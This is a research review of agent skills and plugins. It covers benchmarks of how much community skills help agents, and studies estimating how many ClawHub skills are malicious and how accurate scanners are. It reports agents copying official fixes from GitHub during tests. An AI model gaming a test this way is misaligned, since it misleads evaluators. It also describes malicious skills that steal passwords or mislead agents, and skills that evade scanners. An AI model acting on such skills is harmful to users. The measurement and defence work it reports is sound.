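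Finding good tasks is difficult too. Tests built from open-source projects often have answers that anyone can look up. When Liu and Han first let their agents use the web, the agents downloaded the official fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models, and Liu and Han had to discard those runs. Coding tests also miss much of what OpenClaw's contributors worked on. Support for another messaging app, an easier installation or a repaired security flaw can matter a lot to users without raising the score.

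The evidence on this question is disappearing. The public archive of ClawHub's skills went offline while Xiong and Zhang were studying it, and so did the text of users' comments. Xiong and Zhang's copy stops on 20 March. Companies also retire old models, so it may soon be impossible to reconstruct the agent that people were using in January.

A cheaper test would run the same model with successive releases of a harness. Liu and Han cite a study that did this with 35 consecutive releases of one coding harness. Scores did not improve significantly, while the agent's token use nearly doubled.

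## Whether community plugins make agents better at their work

Plugins might have helped OpenClaw's agents a lot, even if thousands of changes to its harness did little. Some clearly help, such as an MCP server that connects an agent to the user's calendar. It is less clear whether a stranger's instructions improve an agent's work on tasks it could already attempt. Several groups tested this in 2026 by running the same tasks with and without a skill. They found improvements ranging from almost none to about 25 percentage points, depending largely on which skills and tasks they chose.

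### Curated skills in SkillsBench

SkillsBench, which the previous section used to compare harnesses, also shows how much skills can help agents. Li and colleagues ran each of 87 tasks on 18 combinations of model and harness, three times with curated skills and three times without. The instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find and open them itself. A run passed only if its result satisfied every check in a test script.

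On average, skills raised the pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, but the gains ranged from 4.1 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 25.7 points for GLM 5.1, both in OpenHands.

Gains in points are hard to compare when agents start from different levels, because an agent that already passes 90% of tasks can gain at most 10 points. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, which is the share of the remaining room for improvement that the skills fill:

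$$g = \frac{p_{\text{skills}} - p_{\text{none}}}{1 - p_{\text{none}}}$$

GPT-5.5 in Codex went from 46.8% to 66.5%, so its normalised gain is

$$g = \frac{0.665 - 0.468}{1 - 0.468} = \frac{0.197}{0.532} \approx 0.37$$

or 37% of the remaining room. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained more points (23.2) but started from only 26.9%, so its normalised gain was lower, at 32%. The average over all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

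The benefit also depended on the field. The last column applies the same formula to each field's average pass rates.

| Field | Tasks | Without skills | With skills | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 28.8 | 50% |
| Media production | 5 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 24.1 | 31% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 18.9 | 27% |
| Industrial systems | 14 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 15.7 | 21% |
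| Finance | 9 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 14.2 | 18% |
| Office work | 14 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 12.6 | 21% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 11.6 | 19% |
| Mathematics | 8 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 9.7 | 18% |

Li and colleagues think skills help most where the training data contained few examples of the right procedure. In one task, agents had to find flood risks in streamflow records from the US Geological Survey. Without skills, they improvised thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9% of the time. With a skill that specified the distribution the Survey uses and the exact function calls for fitting it, they passed 68.5% of the time. Software and mathematics are probably better covered in training, so skills help less there.

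Tasks with skills of ordinary length gained 21.5 points, while the five tasks with the longest documentation gained only 0.7. Tasks with four or more skills gained about half as much as those with fewer. The arrangement of the material also seems to matter somewhat. *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared putting the same knowledge in one long file with putting it in a short main file that pointed to others. Agents passed 17 more of 410 runs with the short main file, a gain of about 4 points.

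### Why these gains may not carry over to public skills

The skills in SkillsBench were much better than most. Li and colleagues scored skills from 0 to 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, and chose the benchmark's skills from the top quarter. Those skills averaged 10.1, compared with 6.2 for public skills.

Reviewers were also selective about the tasks, accepting 87 of the 400 that contributors submitted. Each task had to be significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks where the skills made no measurable difference. This is reasonable for a benchmark that compares how well agents use skills, but it makes an average improvement almost inevitable.

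Li and colleagues call their set-up optimistic. The 16.6-point average is a good estimate of what a well-written skill adds when the task calls for one. Someone who installs a skill from ClawHub usually doesn't know whether it is well written or whether their task calls for it.

The result still counts in favour of community plugins, because some of the benchmark's skills came from public repositories. Outsiders can evidently write skills that help a lot, but a registry mixes these with tens of thousands of others.

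### Public skills for programmers

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *SWE-Skills-Bench* around existing skills. They chose 98 public software engineering skills from a marketplace's leaderboards and matched each with a real GitHub project. For each skill, a language model wrote ten tasks that the skill should help with, and tests to check the results. Four combinations of model and harness each did every task once with the skill and once without, which made 3,920 pairs of runs.

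On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. This is a normalised gain of about 1.5%, compared with 25.5% in SkillsBench. In 69% of pairs, the skill didn't change the result.

Han and colleagues also tested each skill separately for a statistically significant effect. Four skills helped, two made the results worse, and 92 had no detectable effect. Even if none of the skills did anything, up to about five could appear helpful or harmful by chance at a 5% significance threshold, so six significant results are not many. But ten assignments are too few to detect a small improvement reliably. The average over all 3,920 pairs is much more reliable than the result for any one skill.

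Kimi K2.6 gained 20.6 points on SkillsBench in OpenHands. With the public programming skills, it gained 0.6 points in Claude Code and lost 0.3 in Codex, so weak models don't explain the difference. The results probably differ partly because agents already did well on these programming assignments without help. Also, nobody had removed the assignments where a skill made no difference.

The most helpful skill covered Viper, a library for handling a program's settings, and raised the share of checks passed from 59.6% to 77.3%. Agents used the library in every run when they had the skill, but in only half of the runs when they didn't. In the other half they wrote their own code, which often failed the tests. Another skill, for testing software, improved GPT-5.4-mini's results in Codex by 41 points, mainly because it led the agent to install the testing tools before starting. With the other three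 combinations of model and software, the agent already did this almost every time, so the skill gave no consistent benefit.

A relevant skill can also mislead an agent. One assignment asked for four files in a folder called "ci". Without a skill, Claude Haiku 4.5 put them there and passed all 16 checks. When it had a skill for this kind of file, it used the different folder given in the skill's template and failed 14 of the checks.

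Users can't assume that a skill that worked for someone else will work for them. With Kimi K2.6, 40 of the 98 skills helped in one harness and hurt in the other. Many of these effects were tiny, and Han and colleagues ran each assignment only once per condition, so chance surely accounts for some of the reversals.

### Skills from ClawHub

A third study, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used SkillsBench tasks but replaced the curated skills with public ones. The researchers collected about 124,000 listings from ClawHub and a marketplace for Claude Code in August 2026. They removed duplicates, incomplete listings, skills in other languages and skills with fewer than 100 downloads, which left 37,596. For each of the 23 tasks that came with a single curated skill, they searched this collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 rank the most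 relevant results. They ran each task three times with each of the top five skills, one at a time.

| Model and harness | No skill | Curated skill | Top-ranked public skill | Average of five public skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

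Averaged over the three rows, a relevant public skill added about 4.4 points and a curated one about 10.1. The OpenClaw row is the best result for the registry, since public skills helped that agent nearly two thirds as much as curated ones did. The smallest model did slightly worse with public skills than with none.

These are probably the best available figures for someone who looks carefully for a skill before installing it. But they rest on only 23 tasks, and the result of a single run changes most of the percentages by 1.4 points. The conditions were also favourable, because a capable model had compared 50 candidate skills for each task and Cheng and colleagues told the agents to use the skill. A person who types "calendar" into ClawHub's search and installs the first result would probably do worse.

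Cheng and colleagues also read the agents' traces to see how a skill can hurt. For an exam-timetabling task, the curated skills include advice to use integer programming, a demanding optimisation method. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills, using a simpler search in at least one, but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills. When its solver stopped during one run, it switched to a simpler method and checked the result. A stronger model can abandon bad advice, which may be why the smallest model benefited least from public skills.

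### Choosing from a large library

A skill does nothing if the agent never opens it. *SkillsBench* provided at most seven skills per task, and Li and colleagues found that agents usually located them without trouble, but an OpenClaw user may have dozens installed.

Researchers measure how well an agent chooses skills by its selection accuracy, which *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines as the share of tasks for which the agent picks the best skill in the library. This metric separates choosing a skill from using it well. If the right skill would add 15 points to an agent's score, but the agent opens it only 60% of the time and otherwise opens none, the library adds 9 points on average.

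*Skill-Use* (2026) tested models with libraries of 1, 10, 20 and 30 skills, where one skill suited the task and the rest were random. Models mostly picked the right skill when it was the only one. Performance dropped visibly with ten skills, especially for weaker models, and changed little after that. Most failures happened because the model didn't open any skill, so the user lost the benefit of the right skill but didn't get advice from an unsuitable one.

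Choosing the right skill may be harder in real libraries. An agent can easily tell a random skill for editing video from one for vaccination reports, but the vet might find forty skills for vaccination reports. According to Chen and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2026) studied larger libraries and found that agents can fail because they choose the wrong skills during a task, as well as because long lists crowd the model's input.

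Publishers could help the model choose between skills by writing better descriptions, since the model gets little other information about them. But *SkillGate* (2026) cites audits that found that a large share of public skills had no usable description.

Even with a good description, an agent can fail to pick the best skill. In 16 of Cheng and colleagues' 69 comparisons of public skills, the skill Claude ranked first did worse than at least one ranked below it. For a task that involved cleaning up laboratory measurements, Claude's first choice was a converter for medical units. The converter needed the units as input, but part of the task was to work out what they were. The second choice, a skill for cleaning clinical data, covered more of the work.

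Cheng and colleagues therefore tried ranking the same skills by how much of the work they supported. They had Claude break each task into single operations and judge whether a skill supported each one fully, partly or not at all, or conflicted with the task's requirements. The score was

$$\text{match} = \frac{N_{\text{full}} + 0.5\,N_{\text{partial}} - N_{\text{conflict}}}{N_{\text{operations}}}$$

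For a task with six operations, a skill that fully supports one and partly supports two would score $(1 + 1)/6 \approx 0.33$. A skill that fully supports four and conflicts with one would score 0.5.

The new first choices passed 4.3 to 5.8 percentage points more often than the old ones. The difference is only three or four extra passes in 69 runs for each combination, so it needs a larger test. If it holds up, a registry could improve its users' results by ranking its existing skills better, without attracting new contributors.

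### Skills that agents write for themselves

Users might not need a registry if their agents could write good skills. Li and colleagues tested this with three combinations of model and harness. They had an agent study the task and write a skill for it, using Anthropic's guide to writing skills. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only that skill.

| Model and harness | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
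|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that agents wrote themselves lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points. Some contained mistakes presented as fact. For a task about a 3D scan, one agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and added a conversion to the skill's script. Another agent ran the script without questioning it and calculated a mass that was off by a factor of about a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to also accept millimetres.

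Bad advice in the skills can't explain the whole drop in the pass rate. In 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined in Codex and Gemini CLI, the second agent never looked at the skill. An unread skill shouldn't change the pass rate, so something else about the setup probably lowered it too. In Claude Code, where the agent wrote the skill and did the task in the same trial, writing the skill sometimes took up effort that the task needed. The experiment shows that this procedure works badly, but it is weaker evidence of whether models can write good instructions.

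Other tests found smaller losses. An earlier version of SkillsBench, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found a loss of 1.3 points. *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a loss of 2.6 points with the newer model GPT-6 Luna.

### Skills improved by trial and error

Tao and colleagues got much better results when the agent could test and revise what it wrote. They start with a skill that contains only general advice. One agent tries it on practice tasks, and a second agent reads the record of what went wrong and may also read the tasks' tests and reference solutions. The second agent then writes one or two revised versions and measures how well they work, while a separate reviewer rejects any that make no real change or that agents never open. This repeats until the second agent stops or has written four versions.

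The instructions for this procedure are also a skill, so Tao and colleagues had the agent improve them first, using the same method. The final skills reached a pass rate of 60.7% with this recursive step and 55.9% without it.

The main comparison covered 83 SkillsBench tasks, with GPT-6 Luna in Codex:

| Source of the skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% |
| Agent, written in one go | 42.9% |
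| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Agent, improved by Skill∞ | 60.7% |

The automatic skills also beat the human-curated ones with another OpenAI model, by 5.3 points, and in OpenCode, by 3.6.

In one task, the agent had to export the parts of a 3D scene. The starting skill failed all five test runs. The second agent saw in the records that single parts came out correctly but combined ones ended up in the wrong place. It added a script that applied the missing transformation, and the revised skill passed all five.

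Most of the automatic skills' overall lead of 4.3 points comes from the five mathematics tasks, where they scored 92% against 40% for human-curated skills. Without those tasks, the lead would shrink to about 1.3 points. Human-curated skills were clearly better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science and finance.

The agent also had advantages over the human authors. It tuned a separate skill for each task, with access to tests and solutions for similar work. SkillsBench requires human authors to write skills for a whole class of problems and rejects any that reveal the answer to a particular one. A person who could revise a skill after watching it fail might well have improved it too.

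### Whether agents still need a human community

These results weaken the claim that agents need thousands of people to write skills for them. On tasks where a computer can check the answer, an agent can already write skills about as good as carefully chosen human-written ones. The agent used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, most of them repeated text the provider had already processed. A company could pay for that once and give the skill to all its customers, without letting strangers publish to a registry.

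The method needs a reliable automatic test, however, which somebody has to write. This is feasible for a 3D export or a calculation, but much harder for a skill about replying tactfully to complaints. The vet's vaccination reports are somewhere in between. An agent could learn the format by trial and error if the regional authority's website rejected incorrect files immediately, but if an official phoned the vet about errors three weeks later, she would need to explain the rules to the agent.

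Human knowledge therefore still matters, but the number of contributors seems to matter less than supporters often suggest. The 87 tasks in SkillsBench, with their tests and curated skills, came from a pool of 142 contributors. ClawHub has tens of thousands of skills, and its users' main problem is finding the few that help.

Writing skills automatically would reduce the need to trust strangers, though Tao and colleagues recommend that somebody still review the results before using them.

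## How many community plugins are harmful, and how well scanners find them

Published estimates of the share of community skills that are harmful or risky range from 0.16% to 49%. Most of the gap comes from differences in what researchers counted as harmful, and much of the rest from which registry they studied and when.

Almost all of these figures are for skills. Liu and colleagues cite an early study of MCP servers that found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and tool descriptions that could mislead an agent in 5.5%.

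### Malware, mistakes and powerful tools

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest estimate, 0.16%. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp, two sites that index skills hosted on GitHub. They called a skill malicious only if it did something harmful when they ran it, such as sending passwords to a stranger, and two reviewers agreed that this looked deliberate. They confirmed 157 malicious skills.

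A month earlier, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu and colleagues) had analysed 31,132 skills from the same two sites and found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. But "vulnerability" here covers malicious code, careless code and code that could be dangerous even without bad intent, because the method couldn't distinguish them. For example, the paper counts a skill as vulnerable if it installs a software library without specifying which version, since someone who later took over the library could change what the skill does.

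A definition like this can largely determine the result. In the sample that Pandey and colleagues scanned in July and August 2026, 2,830 of 6,309 listings depended on something with no fixed version. A study that counted this as a vulnerability would report a rate of about 45% or more.

Liu and colleagues also found patterns that "strongly suggest malicious intent" in 5.2% of their skills, or about 1,600. They gave each pattern a fixed severity, rating obfuscated code as high and the use of administrator rights as medium, whatever the skill was for. Behavioural tests a month later confirmed only 157 malicious skills in a collection three times as large. The tests certainly missed some, but it seems unlikely that criminals wrote most of the 1,600.

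Security tools also make harmful skills harder to identify, because a program for testing a company's defences has to do things that look like an attack. About two thirds of security-tool skills had a vulnerability by Liu and colleagues' definition. Even the two security researchers who labelled 200 skills as a reference for the study disagreed about 34 of them at first.

The security company Snyk got three very different figures from one set of 3,984 skills. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites its count of 76 confirmed malicious payloads, which would mean 1.9% of the skills were malicious if each payload was in a different one. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites the same work for critical flaws in 13.4% of the skills and less serious ones, such as careless handling of passwords, in 36.8%.

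### How a few publishers can change the rate

Koi Security's audit of ClawHub found that 11.9% of skills were malicious. VPNCentral's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning to block malicious ClawHub skills* dates the audit to 1 February. The audit's rate is about 75 times the rate that Liu and colleagues confirmed, although both counted deliberate harm. The ClawHavoc campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills. Among the 2,522 skills outside the campaign, the rate was 0.24%, which is close to Liu and colleagues' result.

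Liu and colleagues' figure depends heavily on one publisher, who used a template to make 85 of the 157 malicious skills, each imitating a different brand. Without those 85, the rate would be 0.07%. A measured rate of malicious skills therefore depends largely on what a few people did that month, and it can be out of date a week later.

*ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 ClawHub skills when OpenClaw had about 141,000 GitHub stars and identified 49 (1.9%) as likely malicious. It probably covered much the same registry as Koi Security's audit. The difference in their results may come from how each audit decided what was malicious, or from skills that ClawHub removed between the two.

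Pandey and colleagues tried to assess malicious intent separately from exposure, meaning how much damage an agent could do with a skill, however honest its author was. They had a language model read every file in each skill and score the skill for malicious intent. It rated 206 of the 6,309 listings malicious and 132 suspicious, together 5.4%. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were tools for attacking other systems, which security testers also use. The researchers counted 49% of all listings as carrying risk, because their exposure was at least medium or the model had found a specific risk in the files. About a quarter of all listings had serious exposure, and seven in ten showed evidence of at least one elevated capability, such as running shell commands.

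These scores have some weaknesses. When Pandey and colleagues repeated 89 scans, 84% of the verdicts stayed the same. Their sample covers only skills of middling popularity, so it doesn't represent either marketplace as a whole. Most of the researchers work for two companies, and their scoring rules are proprietary, so others can't easily repeat the work.

Holzbauer and colleagues also collected the results of three marketplaces' own scanners, which flagged between 6% and 46.8% of skills.

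| Source | Skills examined | Date | Method | What "harmful" means | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on skills.rest and skillsmp | January 2026 | Pattern matching, sandbox test, two reviewers | Deliberate abuse, confirmed by behaviour | 0.16% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Early 2026 | Audit against a standard list of AI security risks | Likely malicious | 1.9% |
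| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 on skills.rest and skillsmp | December 2025 | Pattern matching and language models | High-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Liu and colleagues | The same 31,132 | December 2025 | The same | Any vulnerability, including carelessness | 26.1% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on ClawHub and skillsmp | July and August 2026 | Language model reads all files | High score for malicious intent | 5.4% |
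| Pandey and colleagues | The same 6,309 | July and August 2026 | The same | At least medium exposure, or any specific risk in the files | 49% |
| Koi Security | 2,857, all of ClawHub | 1 February 2026 | Audit with an agent, researcher checks each finding | Malicious | 11.9% |
| SkillsDirectory, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 36,109 | March 2026 | Fixed rules | Flagged as suspicious | 6.0% |
| Skills.sh, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 86,800 | March 2026 | Several outside scanners | Flagged as suspicious | 23.0% |
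| ClawHub, in Holzbauer and colleagues | 18,412 | March 2026 | VirusTotal and a language model | Flagged as suspicious | 46.8% |

### What the surrounding project reveals about a flag

The share of skills flagged can depend as much on the scanner as on the marketplace. On ClawHub, Holzbauer and colleagues found that OpenClaw's own scanner flagged 42% of the skills it had checked and VirusTotal 36%, while Cisco's scanner flagged 17%. The 46.8% probably includes every skill that either of ClawHub's two scanners flagged.

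Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them (31%), but only one scanner flagged 6,032 of those, and all five agreed on just 33 (0.12%). The reported rate therefore depends on how many scanners must agree. Counting projects instead of skills also raises the rate. In a larger set of Skills.sh skills, 19% had at least one flag, but 46% of the GitHub repositories (project folders) contained at least one flagged skill, because many repositories contain several skills.

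Most scanners examine a skill on its own, so one that reads server passwords might look alarming even if it belongs to a well-documented backup program. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore had a language model compare skills with the repositories around them. They started with skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated high-risk. Of the 2,887 pairs of a skill and its repository they evaluated, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

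This is a share of flagged pairs, so unlike the 0.16%, it doesn't estimate how many skills are malicious. It also doesn't correct ClawHub's 46.8%, because ClawHub hosts its skills itself, and Holzbauer and colleagues had to leave them out for lack of a repository to compare. The model also saw only short extracts from each project. Two researchers checked a random sample by hand and judged all 18 available repositories benign, but with so few, up to about 15% of the repositories could still be harmful at the 95% confidence level.

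The result nevertheless makes it hard to believe that a quarter or half of public skills are designed to steal from their users. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend treating scanner results as alerts that need interpretation.

They also found 121 skills on Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose names a stranger could have claimed, a danger that scanning the skills' files wouldn't reveal. The researchers reserved the account names and told the marketplaces. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, but one had 2,032.

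### What the rates mean for someone with ten skills

Suppose a user installs ten skills chosen at random from a registry where a share $p$ of all skills is malicious. The chance of getting at least one malicious skill is

$$1 - (1-p)^{10}$$

If 0.16% of skills are bad, a person who installs ten at random has about a 1.6% chance of getting at least one bad one. At 12%, roughly the rate in Koi Security's audit, the chance is 72%. Many people might accept the lower risk for an assistant that saves them an hour a day, but hardly anyone would knowingly accept the higher one. At the 26.1% reported in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, the chance is 95%, but a skill counted as bad there may only use a library without pinning its version.

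Downloads are concentrated on popular skills. The most popular 1% of skills on ClawHub had 21% of all downloads when Xiong and Zhang counted them in June. Popular skills may be a little safer. In Pandey and colleagues' sample from ClawHub, the share with signs of a threat fell from 4.6% among the least downloaded skills to 2.0% among the most downloaded. On skillsmp, which shows stars instead of downloads, popularity made no clear difference. Publishers can also fake popularity, as some did in the early attacks on ClawHub.

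Attackers target particular kinds of users. At the end of January, someone looking for ten cryptocurrency trading tools was in much more danger than someone looking for ten recipe collections, because the ClawHavoc attackers had disguised many of their skills as trading tools.

The risks from different skills can also be linked. If a user gets all ten skills from one publisher, and publishers are either entirely honest or entirely malicious, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill stays at 0.16% instead of rising to 1.6%, but an affected user would have ten malicious skills. If ten users each installed one skill, the expected total number of malicious skills would be the same, but each affected user would have only one.

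### Why nobody knows how many victims there are

None of these studies counts people who lost money or passwords. Researchers can download a malicious skill and see what it does, but they can't see the computers it has run on.

Registries have only partial records of installations. According to ClawHub's security page, installations by logged-in users may send ClawHub minimal usage data, unless the user turns this off. Xiong and Zhang left installation counts out of their analysis because the counts were too low. Download counts are more complete, but they can greatly overstate the number of real users. Sites like skillsmp mostly list skills hosted on GitHub, where people can copy them without the site recording it.

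Victims may not know whether a skill caused their loss. If a thief empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet in May, the password might have come from a skill installed in February or from something unrelated. The number of malicious skills is a poor measure of the number of victims, because one popular skill can do more harm than 300 that hardly anyone installs.

### How ClawHub screens skills

ClawHub began automatic screening in February 2026 through a partnership with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that combines results from many security companies. OpenClaw said this would cover every skill in the registry, though the maintainers cautioned that scanning was "not a silver bullet". According to The Hacker News, ClawHub computed a fingerprint of each skill and looked it up in VirusTotal's database. If the skill was new, VirusTotal analysed it with a tool called Code Insight. ClawHub then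 automatically approved benign skills, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned skills daily in case they had changed.

Scanners that look for known malware can miss skills that do harm in other ways. IT Brief New Zealand mentions a skill presented as a log summariser that sends data elsewhere. Another skill might point the agent to a legitimate tool that could erase a company's working systems if the agent misused it.

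Since the collaboration with Nvidia began in June, three tools have checked each new version of a skill. Static analysis looks for dangerous code and text, such as commands that collect passwords or install software from untrusted sources. VirusTotal looks mainly for malware. Nvidia's SkillSpector uses fixed rules and a language model to assess the skill's instructions and declared abilities. According to OpenClaw, an agent running OpenAI's Codex then considers all three reports along with the skill's origin and moderation history. This last step, called ClawScan, gives a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) explains that SkillSpector's findings don't block a skill by themselves.

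OpenClaw says all this happens before publication. Pandey and colleagues, who scanned ClawHub listings in July and August, write that its documentation described no mandatory review before publication. They didn't test the process, and the documentation may have been out of date.

It makes sense for ClawScan to give an overall verdict, since the three tools look for different things, but the accuracy of that verdict is uncertain. Xiong and Zhang report that the study closest to theirs used ClawScan's verdicts as its reference standard and left a comparison with human reviewers for later.

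### How often the scanners are right

Xiong and Zhang compared the results of three scanners on ClawHub listings: VirusTotal, static analysis and a scanner based on a language model. In June 2026, 61,990 listings had a clear result from all three. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of the 61,990. Nearly all the flags were "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The language-model scanner rated 22,862 listings suspicious and one malicious, while VirusTotal rated 210 malicious.

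Disagreement between scanners doesn't show which one is right, so two people with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They worked separately, then discussed their differences and decided that 69 of the skills deserved a flag.

| Scanner | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Static analysis | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
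| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

Sensitivity is the share of flag-worthy skills that the scanner flagged. Specificity is the share of the other skills that it did not flag, and precision is the share of its flags that the reviewers agreed with. The language-model scanner found far more of the skills that worried the reviewers, but it also raised more false alarms. The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that none of the scanners had flagged.

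The reviewers flagged skills that they thought a person should look at more closely, perhaps because of a privacy or financial concern. The 39% of flagged skills that ClawHub missed were therefore not necessarily malware. VirusTotal's sensitivity is low partly because it wasn't designed to find skills that need this kind of review, and many of the skills it missed may have contained no malware.

The reviewed skills are also a small and unusual group. Xiong and Zhang could include a skill only if its latest version exactly matched an archived copy from 20 March. Only 276 skills met this and their other conditions. They drew the 180 from this pool, and the percentages apply to the whole pool. It contains no skills from the later part of the boom and none that had changed since March, so the scanners' accuracy on new uploads could be quite different. The estimates are imprecise because there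 were so few cases, and the language-model scanner's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 70%.

Guo and colleagues tested detection of actual malware on a much larger scale, running 12 tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. An automated process created most of the malicious skills for the test and checked in a sandbox that they misbehaved. The best tool designed for skills had an F1 score (which combines precision and sensitivity) of 88.6%. Some tools designed for other purposes were useless here because they flagged nearly everything. One flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

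VirusTotal's sensitivity varied by 66 percentage points depending on which malicious skills Guo and colleagues tested it on. It was among the best tools on skills collected from real registries and among the worst on the broader set. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills from real registries, so a scanner could do very well on them by recognising a single campaign. A registry that judges its scanner by past attacks may therefore overestimate how well it will detect new ones.

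### Why most flagged skills can be harmless

Even a fairly accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a registry has 100,000 skills and 160 of them are malicious. Its scanner finds 61% of the malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then finds about 98 malicious skills and flags 4,992 harmless ones, so the share of flagged skills that are malicious is

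$$\frac{98}{98 + 4{,}992} \approx 0.019$$

or about 2%. If the scanner wrongly flagged 19% of harmless skills, as the language-model scanner did with the skills that Xiong and Zhang's reviewers considered acceptable, the share would be 0.5%. For half of all flags to be correct, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless skill in 1,000.

The language-model scanner had a precision of 67% in the audit because so many of the skills there deserved a flag. The figures in the table imply that the reviewers would have flagged about 39% of the pool. If the reviewers had been looking only for malware, the scanner's precision would have been much lower, unless it also raised far fewer false alarms.

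A flag is more likely to be correct during an attack. If 12% of the 100,000 skills were malicious, the scanner in the illustration would find 7,320 of them and wrongly flag 4,400 harmless ones, so about 62% of its flags would be correct. A user would have had good reason to take a warning much more seriously in the first days of February than in a quiet month.

A clean scan result is less reassuring than it looks, because most skills were harmless to begin with. If 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious, the scanner leaves about 94,900 unflagged, including 62 malicious ones. The chance that an unflagged skill is malicious is about 1 in 1,500, down from 1 in 625 before the scan. This reduction is useful, but users who become less careful because of a clean result could easily lose the benefit.

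A registry that deleted every flagged skill in this example would remove about 50 harmless skills for each malicious one. If it put a warning on every flagged skill instead, users would probably learn to ignore the warnings. It can do better by using the scanner to decide which skills need a slower check.

### Testing skills by running them

Liu and colleagues found their 157 malicious skills in three steps. They first searched all 98,380 skills for suspicious patterns, using text rules and a language model. They then ran the 4,287 candidates in isolated containers that held fake passwords, and recorded any attempt to send the passwords out, along with other network connections and file changes. Finally, two researchers independently reviewed every skill that had done something suspicious.

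| Stage | Skills remaining | Share confirmed malicious in the end |
|---|---|---|
| All skills collected | 98,380 | 0.16% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 3.7% |
| Did something suspicious when run | 762 | 20.6% |
| Confirmed by both researchers | 157 | 100% |

Each stage left fewer skills, a larger share of them malicious, so a registry can screen in stages to reduce false alarms. But four out of five skills that behaved suspiciously were still not confirmed as malware. Most of these were legitimate tools for jobs such as managing passwords or testing security.

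The whole process took about 72 hours on a server with 64 processor cores, or roughly 4,600 core-hours. At an illustrative price of five cents per core-hour, that is about $230 for nearly 100,000 skills. Fewer than one in twenty were run in the sandbox, and running all of them would have cost much more.

Manual review is more expensive. The two researchers who labelled skills for *Agent Skills in the Wild* needed 15 to 30 minutes for each. If each of the 762 reviews took both researchers half an hour, they would have worked 762 hours in total, or about five months of full-time work for one person.

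Other methods can reduce the number of skills people have to review. Holzbauer and colleagues spent about one cent per skill to have a model compare it with its repository, or a fifth of that when they could reuse text the model had already processed. At one cent each, checking as many skills as ClawHub had in June would cost about $650.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, saved money by having a small model pick out the passages most likely to influence an agent and a larger model read only those. The larger model processed 2.8 times less text than if it had read every skill in full, and the system found a similar number of malicious skills. They scanned about 134,000 skills from ClawHub and two other marketplaces, reviewed 359 that the system had flagged, and confirmed 131 as malicious, counting tools for attacking other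 systems separately. Of the 131, 82 looked harmless on the surface, and the existing scanners used for comparison missed most of these.

Sandbox tests also miss some harmful skills. Liu and colleagues stopped each run after 60 seconds, and a skill may do nothing harmful in its first minute. To estimate how many they had missed, they examined a tenth of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. About 1.9% of this sample were real attacks, which suggests roughly 80 among the 4,130 and would raise the overall rate from 0.16% to 0.24%.

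Another 93.2% of this sample contained code that runs only under some condition and did not run during the test. If every such skill were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%. That is surely far too high, because the initial search also picks up ordinary code, but the untriggered code is a reason to treat 0.16% as a minimum. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never tested in the sandbox.

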